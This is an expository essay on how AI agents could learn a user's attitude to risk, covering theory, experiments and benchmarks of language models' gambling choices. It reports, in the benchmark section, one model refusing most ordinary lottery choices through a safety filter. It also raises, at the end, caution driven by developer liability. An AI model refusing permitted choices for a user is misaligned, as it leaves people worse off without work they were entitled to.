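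*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict the next cigarette well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an agent with the wrong model of her mistakes might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could stay up writing again.

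### One refused bet, two users

An agent can't learn from behaviour alone which bias to build into its model to account for a person's inconsistent choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in a general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Two invented users illustrate the problem.

Ruth minds losing a dollar 2.25 times as much as she welcomes gaining one, and she makes no mistakes. Maya values every dollar equally, but she exaggerates losses by a factor of 2.25 whenever she chooses. By the earlier calculation for Samuelson's colleague, both score the $200/$100 bet at −12.5 and refuse it. They will also agree about every other bet, because they weigh gains and losses the same way when they choose. Yet an agent should refuse the bet for Ruth and accept it for Maya, who gains $50 on average.

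Other explanations fit just as well. The table lists five, including three that nobody would take seriously.

| What she values | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, with losses counting 2.25 times (Ruth) | Picks the best option | Refusing |
| Every dollar equally (Maya) | Exaggerates losses, then picks the best option | Accepting |
| Making exactly the choices she makes | Picks the best option | Refusing |
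| Nothing at all | Follows fixed habits | Either |
| The exact opposite of what Ruth values | Picks the worst option | Accepting |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns a person's goals into behaviour her planner. If R is the reward function that represents her goals, p is her planner and π is everything she would do in every possible situation, then R and p fit her behaviour when p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any R, some p makes this equation true. The proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the agent knows π completely.

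The agent could fall far short of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever the agent does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function it can't rule out.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this rule on explanations of a person's choices, each of which pairs what the person wants with how they choose. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring the simplest pairs leads to the wrong ones.

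Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the user's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour alone. The third and fourth explanations in the table are close to the shortest possible, because each adds only "she wants nothing" or "she wants to do this" to the description of what the user does.

The fifth explanation shows that choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If Ruth's goals and planner fit her choices, putting a minus sign in front of both gives another pair that fits, and the two minus signs make the program barely longer.

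A believable account of someone's biases, by contrast, seems to need a great deal of extra information. In one experiment, people looked at the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of such a person would have to include the size of the error for each kind of purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples like that one, differences between cultures in what counts as rational, and the long failure to find a simple theory. They label the claim a conjecture, and the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

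The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of Ruth is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages only by requiring a "reasonable" one, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. This is a gap in the argument, but a developer can't exploit it, because they would need to know the true account already to design a language that favours it.

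People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which the two call normative assumptions. The checks for loss aversion described earlier rely on several of these. One is that wording should not change a user's answer, which few users would dispute. Prospect-theory correction makes a much stronger assumption, that all loss aversion and probability weighting are errors.

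Information about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has a better hand. An observer who knew whether she had considered the cards or Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. An agent might get a little evidence of this kind by seeing which figures a user opens before she decides, but it would still have to assume that she used them.

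### Early attempts to build in the biases

Before and after this result, researchers tried to build specific biases into the inference. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. Between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31, but when day 30 comes she switches to the $100.

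Evans and colleagues tested a program that infers preferences from the routes simulated diners take through a small grid of streets. One diner chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, her choices imply that she prefers doughnuts. The program, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even odds, and it depends on three meals and on assumptions about how people give in to temptation. When 120 people judged similar walks by a diner who had previously gone to the café, they also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

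Robotics researchers have used prospect theory in the same way. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or accelerate and risk a $500 ticket. Most said they would stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating had the higher expected reward. A model with prospect theory's values and probability weights could explain this choice, but a noisily rational model could not.

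The researchers then had a robot arm help people stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. In the laboratory, ten people chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the same cup as its partner. When it used prospect theory, it predicted the stable tower, and the pairs finished sooner.

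The 1992 parameters give the unstable tower a score of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so a robot using them would have predicted the wrong choice. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted the parameters to their own participants' choices. In an online version with 50 people, they tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters.

Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, but it scores only one point less on average, and someone who prefers 20 certain points to an 80% chance of nothing isn't necessarily making a mistake. The robot didn't have to settle this, because it only had to predict the choice well enough to keep its arm out of the way. An agent that chose the tower on someone's behalf would have to judge whether the preference was a mistake.

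Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan, then used it to infer what those people wanted. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they still needed assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The other was either that the agent knows her goals in some of those tasks or that she plans almost optimally. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the accuracy lost through the network's imprecise planning outweighed this gain. They concluded that agents would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and relying on known ones.

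A bias can help the agent learn what a person wants if the agent understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole could head for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her path doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist heads for the larger reward, but the agent can infer her preference from this only if it already knows that she is an optimist.

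### Should she show the agent her choices or write instructions?

Large language models have made another approach practical. A developer can give the model a user's past choices or her description of what she wants, and let it decide for her without specifying any theory of her mistakes. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which kind of information works better.

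Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Each subject first chose between the two lotteries in 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still available on screen, each wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. Finally, the subjects chose for themselves in 13 new, similar pairs. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that these last choices would serve as the test, so that nobody would try to match their own prompt.

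For each subject, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the subject's 13 earlier choices and the other received the prompt the subject had written. Subjects had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus could depend on a lottery either agent picked. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts were useless and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, which left 267.

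The table shows how often each source of information led to the choice that the subject later made.

| Information | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The same 13 choices, using an expected-utility formula instead of Claude | 75% |

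The agent that saw the choices did better than the one that read the prompt. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, at less than half a question in 13. Even with the full set of choices, the agent got only about one more answer right than it did with no information about the subject.

The kind of choice mattered more than the number of choices. In easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, so nearly everyone answered alike and the answers revealed little about any one person. Two choices from harder pairs, or two from pairs that tested for violations of the independence axiom, were enough to match the prompt.

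Many subjects evidently found their preferences hard to put into words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546. The subjects' prompts also used words such as "highest" and "chance" much more often. Claude's prompts did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey these preferences.

Subjects differed widely, which the averages don't show. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang traced part of this variation to Allais-type patterns. In one set of questions, subjects chose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, then between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. The second question divides both probabilities by four, so a person who satisfies independence chooses the same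 prize both times. Each subject had four opportunities to reverse their choice in this or a related way.

Among people who showed no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the prompt-reading agent and 2.6 for the choice-reading agent, so the fitted gap reached about seven points for people who showed all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show up in choices. Someone who answered carelessly would also show reversals, about two out of four if she answered by coin toss. Carelessness would explain why both agents did worse with these people, but it explains less easily why the gap between the agents grew.

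Subjects also had to choose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate, especially among those who chose the prompt, for whom the choice-reading agent was better on average.

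Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found much the same results. This tests whether the finding depends on one model, but not whether it holds for other people, since the choices and prompts were the same. GPT-5.4 reached 71% with the prompts it wrote for itself, no better than with the subjects' own prompts, and 74% with Claude's.

### Predicting her choice does not show that it serves her

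The experiment scored an agent on whether it matched what the subject did later, so an agent got credit for repeating a mistake that the subject made in both halves. Ruth and Maya would make identical choices, so one agent could predict both of them perfectly and still cost Maya $50 on average each time it refused the bet.

The expected-utility formula in the last row of the table has one parameter for caution and another for random slips, and it can only treat the Allais reversals as slips. Ellis and Huang also tried cumulative prospect theory, which can accommodate the reversals, and report similar accuracy. The two theories can assign a user quite different utilities, so an agent can't tell which utilities are hers by checking which theory predicts better.

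The same formula is a simple form of closest-fit expected utility. An agent that followed it would have agreed with the subjects' later choices about as often as Claude did, which gives that policy some support. But the test used lotteries for small bonuses, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones, so it doesn't show that a function fitted to such choices would suit decisions about a pension.

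Suppose a subject writes the prompt "take the higher average payment" and then chooses a smaller certain sum. Ellis and Huang would count the prompt as a failure to communicate her preferences. She may instead have described how she would like to choose, having just looked over her 13 decisions and knowing that the prompt might determine her pay. Claude's prompts don't resolve this, because Claude derived them from her choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that stated and revealed preferences can diverge, for instance when people give in to temptation, and that it may then be unclear which to count as true.

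### How reliable are the ways of measuring an attitude to risk?

An agent setting up an account for a new user has no record of her choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the methods it could use to learn what she wants, and asked whether each is reliable (gives consistent results) and valid (measures what it claims to measure).

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option. In a well-known one that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount starts at 10% and rises by ten points in each row. Someone who is risk neutral about money switches to the riskier option in the fifth row, where its average payoff is $1.98, compared with $1.80 for the safer one. People who switch later are more risk averse. Between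 56% and 81% of the subjects, depending on the condition, were risk averse.

Price lists can be tiring, and people may tend to switch near a particular position in the list whatever the amounts. Choosing between two lotteries is simpler, but the agent needs many such choices, or some background data, to estimate anything.

Both methods are less valid when no money is at stake, as in a typical set-up quiz. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious with real payoffs than with hypothetical ones, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the payoffs were real. A user who answers a quiz about hypothetical money may therefore seem more willing to take risks than she will be with her savings.

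Measures of how cautious people are also vary with the method used. People are much more cautious when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and they behave differently when they name a price than when they pick one of two options. Holt and Laury concluded in a 2014 literature review that the method also changes who ranks as more cautious, so the most cautious person by one method may not be the most cautious by another. This is a bigger problem than if one method simply gave higher figures than another.

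Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks is much cruder but seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues had about 22,000 Germans rate their willingness from 0 to 10, and the answers predicted what people did in experiments with real payoffs. Willingness to take risks in one area of life, such as driving, health or money, correlated at about 0.5 with willingness in another, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation. The rest depended on the area, so a user who risks missing flights may still be careful with her pension.

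Asking about specific past events is less promising. People forget what the alternatives were, remember unpleasant surprises best and may distort their answers to look sensible. Records from a trading app or a booking site avoid those problems, and they concern the same kind of decision the agent will make. But the agent may infer too much from them. If a user booked an expensive flight because she never scrolled down to the cheap one, her purchase doesn't show that she preferred the expensive flight.

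Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend starting with the general question and sorting users into broad classes. For an international flight, the agent would plan to arrive six hours early for a user who answers 0 or 1, three hours early for one who answers 4 to 6, and one hour early for one who answers 9 or 10. It would then adjust based on what the user does and says about flights, but would not apply that adjustment to her investments. They say the proposal needs more research.

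Clatterbuck and colleagues studied a different task from Ellis and Huang, whose findings two years later seem to contradict their preference for self-report over lottery choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues were worried about applying an estimate from hypothetical lotteries to other parts of life, while Ellis and Huang used choices with real money to predict very similar choices in the same session. Ellis and Huang also used a page of instructions rather than a number from 0 to 10, and did not test whether giving Claude that number would have helped. For an agent that books flights, past flights are probably the best evidence, and the general question is a reasonable substitute until the person has booked some.

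### When the agent should ask, and what

An agent could also ask questions as it works. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether the person would accept a longer layover for a smaller chance of delay, or, after a trade, how satisfied they were with it. They also cite 2024 work by Handa and colleagues on choosing each question so that the answer removes as much uncertainty as possible.

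The agent has to be clear about whether it is trying to learn what a person will choose or what she values. Ellis and Huang's agent learned a fair amount about what a subject would choose next from two hard lottery choices, but no number of such choices would let it distinguish Ruth from Maya. To do that, the agent has to ask about something other than a bet, such as whether a recent loss bothered the person as much as she had expected, and it must assume that her answer is evidence of what she values. That assumption is also normative, but it is much weaker than assuming that she never makes mistakes.

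A rough calculation shows when such a question is worth the interruption. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the user is like Ruth rather than Maya, and suppose that a dollar gained is worth the same to both. The earlier calculation for the share of loss aversion that reflects real harm then applies, with q in place of π, so an agent that can't ask should accept the $200/$100 bet if q is below 0.8 and refuse otherwise. At q = 0.5, accepting is worth $18.75. If the agent could learn for certain which user it had, it would refuse for Ruth and accept for Maya, which is worth $25 on average, so the answer is worth $6.25. An answer is worth the most, $10, when q is exactly 0.8.

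Few people would want to be asked how they feel about losing money when the answer is worth only $6.25. But if the agent will use the answer for 50 such bets over a year, and Ruth would feel each loss separately, the answer is worth about $312. The agent should therefore ask early about rules it will apply many times, and rarely about a single small decision.

The way an agent asks questions can also change the choices it is trying to learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the product. An agent that described every risky option in terms of what the user could lose would make her refuse more of them, and might then record her as cautious. The agent should at least store the wording of the options with her choices.

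When a user's written instructions conflict with her past choices, an agent can reasonably ask her which to follow. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the later choices and the two GPT-5.4 agents on 28%. The researchers then gave each model both the prompt and the past choices. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, so the same information could lead to different decisions depending on which company's model a user chose. Neither model could ask the user what she wanted. An agent that could might point out that she asked for the highest average but has turned down three bets that offered it, and ask whether to follow her instructions or her past choices from now on.

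## What do today's AI systems do when they take risks for a user?

When instructions and past choices leave a decision open, an agent falls back on whatever attitude to risk its language model has. People are beginning to rely on that attitude with real money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) mentions that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated accounts.

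### How much a model will give up for certainty

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. In the basic task, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure number of tokens. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15, and the model faces each of the eleven choices 50 times. The researchers then fit a curve to its answers:

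P(takes x for sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x)))

The certainty equivalent, −b₀/b₁, is the amount at which this probability is one half. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a model with a certainty equivalent of 8 gives up an average of 2 tokens to avoid the risk.

OpenAI's full-size models have become less cautious, with the certainty equivalent rising from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's average is 10. This is probably because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. If a model gambles when offered a sure 9 but takes a sure 10, the fitted curve puts the switch at about 9.5. At 10 the options have the same average, so a model that is risk neutral about tokens may pick either. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, most models took the sure option in ties like this.

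A model that chose the gamble over a sure 10 tokens but took a sure 11 would score about 10.5 and be just as risk neutral. The test also can't distinguish exact neutrality from slight caution, since a model that valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens would give the same eleven answers. The researchers describe GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 10.02, as risk seeking, but a risk-neutral model could easily get that score.

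They also measured how much each model's certainty equivalent varied when they repeated or reworded the question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four models. Its spread for repeated questions was 0.312 tokens, while none of the others exceeded 0.034. Its certainty equivalent also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 substantially more stable than the other three, which contradicts these scores, since a larger spread means a less steady model.

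### When the payoff goes to a person

In another part of the benchmark, the researchers varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a human or another AI system. When choosing for a human, the model had to estimate what that person would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
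| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The other four showed no meaningful difference. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret the lack of difference as a strong commitment to maximising expected value, though a model might also have assumed that the person was risk neutral.

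If tokens were dollars, prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters would value this gamble at about $7.50. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 value it at close to that when they choose for a human, as GPT-4.1 did without being asked to. GPT-5.6's valuation is further from that figure. Given the choice between this gamble and a sure 9 tokens for a user with those preferences, GPT-5.6 would gamble, while Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 would usually take the 9 tokens. The match with the 1992 figure may be a coincidence, and it doesn't show whether an agent should be risk neutral on someone else's behalf.

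When the researchers added that each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini moved a further 0.67 tokens away from the gamble. Kimi K3 moved 0.39 tokens towards it, and GPT-5.6 didn't change.

### Larger stakes and a pension fund

Testing an agent with a small sum before trusting it with her savings could mislead a user, because models in the benchmark became more cautious as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average, with averages from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average for certainty at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 from nothing to about 8%.

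Someone who owns $50,000 and has logarithmic utility should give up about 13% to avoid the risk of the largest gamble, so that much caution is unremarkable there. On the $10 gamble, the same person should give up less than a tenth of a cent. Opus 5 and Gemini gave up about 50 cents, and by Rabin's theorem no plausible utility function for total wealth can explain that.

The researchers also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, the model invests a teachers' pension fund for ten years. It chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return, which varies between trials, and a fund with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly cautious in this scenario, although GPT-5.6 and Gemini were close to risk-neutral in nearly every other one.

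Even the meaning of "risk neutral" is unclear in this case. The benchmark treats the average of the two rates, 7%, as neutral. But a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, for an average of $2.16, the same as at a steady 8%. A model that is risk neutral about the final sum would therefore turn down a guaranteed 7.5%, and the benchmark would count it as risk seeking.

Two of Opus 5's published replies show how much can depend on the calculation. In both cases, the fixed return was 5%. In one reply, Opus 5 chose the fixed return, arguing that a pension fund can't easily absorb a shortfall and that the gamble was worth less than 5% at a relative risk aversion of about 5. (This is a standard measure of caution, and logarithmic utility scores 1.) In the other, it chose the gamble, claiming that this was worth about 5.9% a year even at a score of 10. That figure is wrong because Opus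 5 applied the formula to a single year's return instead of the amount after ten years. The correct values are 3.7% a year at a score of 5 and 2.8% at a score of 10, so only the first reply's argument is sound.

Such slips were rare across the benchmark, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice. Still, the explanations suggest that newer models are more neutral because they less often reject the higher average because of details in the story, not because they are better at calculating averages, which most older models could already do. Among OpenAI replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

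*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues instead that models acquired stable risk-taking "personalities" from their training. Mikaelson and colleagues' explanation seems better for models that simply pick the option with the higher average, but it doesn't fit Opus 5, which often worked out the averages and then chose the safer option for other reasons.

### Refusing to choose

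Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time when the tokens were for itself and 69% of the time when they were for a human, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused less often when the human's tokens were worth money. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused.

The researchers describe this as more extreme risk aversion, but a refusal is not a choice of the safe option. The order of the options also affected the refusal rate far more than it should if refusals reflected an attitude to risk. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system could make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason, so they may reveal little about the model's own attitude. If an offer expires while an agent refuses to choose, the user could end up worse off than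 with either option.

### Loss aversion, framing and the axioms

The benchmark used only even chances of gains, so it could not detect loss aversion or probability weighting. Marks and Vollberg tested nine models on choices between a sure amount and an even gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, which is too low to make a model refuse the $200/$100 bet. The average for people is nearly 2.

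Llama 4 Maverick gambled slightly too much in the token task, but in Marks and Vollberg's choices it gambled only 32% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payoff. Mikaelson and colleagues also found the model more cautious with dollars than with tokens. As with people, how cautious a model appears depends partly on how researchers measure caution.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how gains and losses would feel. When asked about one amount at a time, most models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. An agent that predicted a user's feelings this way might get a different answer depending on whether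 it considered one outcome or several. But the models were rating their own feelings, so the results don't show how well they would predict a user's.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy the four axioms. Models satisfied them more often when they generated reasoning before answering. Some of the tests, including the one for independence, gave the model a goal such as maximising money, so those tests don't show whether a model given no such goal would choose A and D in Allais's problem.

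A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, showed little loss aversion and almost no probability weighting, but it reversed the endowment effect, giving lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. If an agent acted on those prices, a dealer could buy the user's possessions and sell them back at a profit.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models complied least with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not change how a model chooses between the first two. This is not the independence axiom that Allais's choices violate. An agent that breaks this rule when comparing flights could switch from one fare to another because the list also includes a third that nobody would book.

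There is less evidence about gain and loss framing in the newest models. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compared five models' choices in various scenarios with their choices in a purely mathematical version. Its author found that both the description of the scenario and the wording of gains and losses affected the models' choices, and suggests that models acquire human biases along with human language. Mikaelson and colleagues' rewordings, such as "5 in 10 times" for 50%, hardly affected GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but none of them turned a gain into a loss, so they don't test the framing in the disease problem.

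### Telling a model how cautious the user is

A user could tell her agent to be careful. Wang, Li and Chen gave six small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025). Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a prompt in a cautious tone, and 44.6 with one in an aggressive tone. The other five models' scores moved in the same directions, although some moved much less.

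Making a model more cautious is not enough for a user who wants to give up 10% of the average return for certainty, but not 40%. Wang and colleagues found that prompts could control the direction of the shift but not its precise size. When Tak and colleagues prompted a model to feel mild fear, it overreacted and never gambled, whatever the odds. The Ellis–Huang experiment suggests that a user can convey more by showing the model her own choices, although the improvement was modest.

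Developers can also train the model. Wang and colleagues start with a utility function, ideally one estimated from a survey of the user, and use it to generate choices between lotteries. They then train the model on those choices, which they found more stable and effective than prompting. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead label invented personas as risk averse, risk neutral or risk seeking and train a model to prefer statements that match the label, though three labels are too coarse for most users.

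*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to shift a model's caution by changing its activations as it runs. The change carried over to tasks quite unlike the choices the researchers used to derive it. That could be a drawback for a user who takes risks with flight connections but not with her pension.

### What training from human judgements does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it written by people who feel strongly about losing money. Many then refine it using human raters, who compare pairs of replies. A second model learns to score each reply so that the noisily rational formula fits the raters' choices. The formula has the same weakness here as when an agent learns from a user. If raters consistently prefer replies that advise against good bets, that advice will score higher, whether the raters value caution or exaggerate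 the losses. Training then makes the language model more likely to give such advice.

Researchers don't know which stage of training produces the attitudes they have measured. Marks and Vollberg found that a version of Llama 3.1 without later training already rated gains more strongly than losses, though they call the result preliminary. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know what training made most new models so neutral.

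One training method takes its formula from prospect theory. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, in 2024. It needs only a label for each reply, desirable or undesirable, instead of a comparison between two. For each reply, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply has become since training began. It compares r with a reference point, z, which is roughly the average of r over the model's own replies. The value of a reply is then:

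λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if it is desirable

λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set the weight of each kind of reply. Training adjusts the model to increase the total value. The curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens on either side, which resembles diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, raising r for a desirable reply from z to z + 10 adds 0.23 to its value, and raising it by another 10 adds only 0.15.

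Training with KTO doesn't make a model choose as prospect theory describes. In KTO, a gain or loss is a change in how likely the model is to write a reply, not a change in anyone's money. The formula has no probability weighting, and developers can set the two λs equal or use them to compensate for having more examples of one kind. What the model learns about bets depends on the labels. If raters mark "Accept, because the bet gains $50 on average" as desirable, KTO makes the model more likely to recommend the $200/$100 bet, and less likely if they mark it as undesirable.

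### What developers' rules say about unwise choices

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users' decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, tells a model to speak up if a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect her decision. It also tells agents that act on their own to stay within an agreed scope, which should cover how much time and money they may spend and when they must stop and ask.

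Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats respecting users' autonomy as part of being helpful. Claude may voice concerns about a decision that is the user's to make, but should then help her carry it out. It should also care about her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If a legal activity endangers only the user, the constitution says Claude should generally favour her autonomy.

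If a user has told her agent to refuse the $200/$100 bet, then under either set of rules the agent could point out that the bet gains $50 on average, but should then refuse it. If she has said nothing about risk, the rules don't specify how much average return the agent should give up for certainty. GPT-5.6 could therefore gamble for her, and Opus 5 could take a sure 9 tokens, without either breaking its developer's rules.

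## Whose attitude to risk should govern a choice made for someone else?

Relatives, doctors and financial advisers have long taken risks for other people. Philosophers usually discuss the question with medical examples. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a patient with a life-threatening condition can have one of two treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each remaining year equally.

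- Treatment 1: she loses two years of life for certain.
- Treatment 2: she has a 10% chance of losing 18 years and otherwise loses none.

Treatment 2 would shorten her life by 1.8 years on average, so she would take it if she were risk neutral about years of life. But she might reasonably give up another 0.2 years on average to rule out losing 18. With years as utilities, Buchak's risk-weighted theory favours Treatment 1 whenever r(0.9) is below 0.89, which is only slightly less than the risk-neutral value of 0.9. Prospect theory also predicts Treatment 1, because it weights the 10% chance of losing 18 years at 17%.

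Suppose someone else must choose for her, and knows the probabilities, how much she values each year and how she feels about risk. Thoma distinguishes three views of what this person should do:

- Permissive: the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own.
- Required: the chooser must apply one particular attitude, whatever they or the patient feel about risk.
- Deferential: the chooser must apply the patient's own attitude, or their best guess at it.

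### The case for each view

Buchak argued in 2017 that we must defer to a person's attitude to risk if we know it. One reason is that this attitude helps determine which gambles are in the person's interest. Treatment 1 is better for a cautious patient, even though Treatment 2 would be better for a risk-neutral patient with the same values. Another reason is respect for autonomy, since the decision would normally be the patient's and the chooser should make it as she would. This reason is weaker for a health minister who decides which treatments to fund, because patients never make that decision themselves.

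The philosopher Luc Bovens took the opposite side in 2015. He thinks it is reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if those people are rational and fully informed. He appeals to the chooser's sense of responsibility. A doctor whose patient loses 18 years under Treatment 2 has to live with having chosen it, and may say that she can't let that happen to a patient in her care.

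Thoma replies that the doctor is no longer choosing purely for the patient if her own distress counts against an option. Bovens must therefore mean that the doctor may choose which attitude to risk to apply. But that doesn't explain why she may only be more cautious than the patient, since she could equally say that she can't let a patient miss the only chance of a decent life. Bovens's argument is even harder to apply to an AI agent, unless the responsibility in question is its developer's. A developer may want its agent to be cautious because it fears lawsuits, but that doesn't make caution better for the user.

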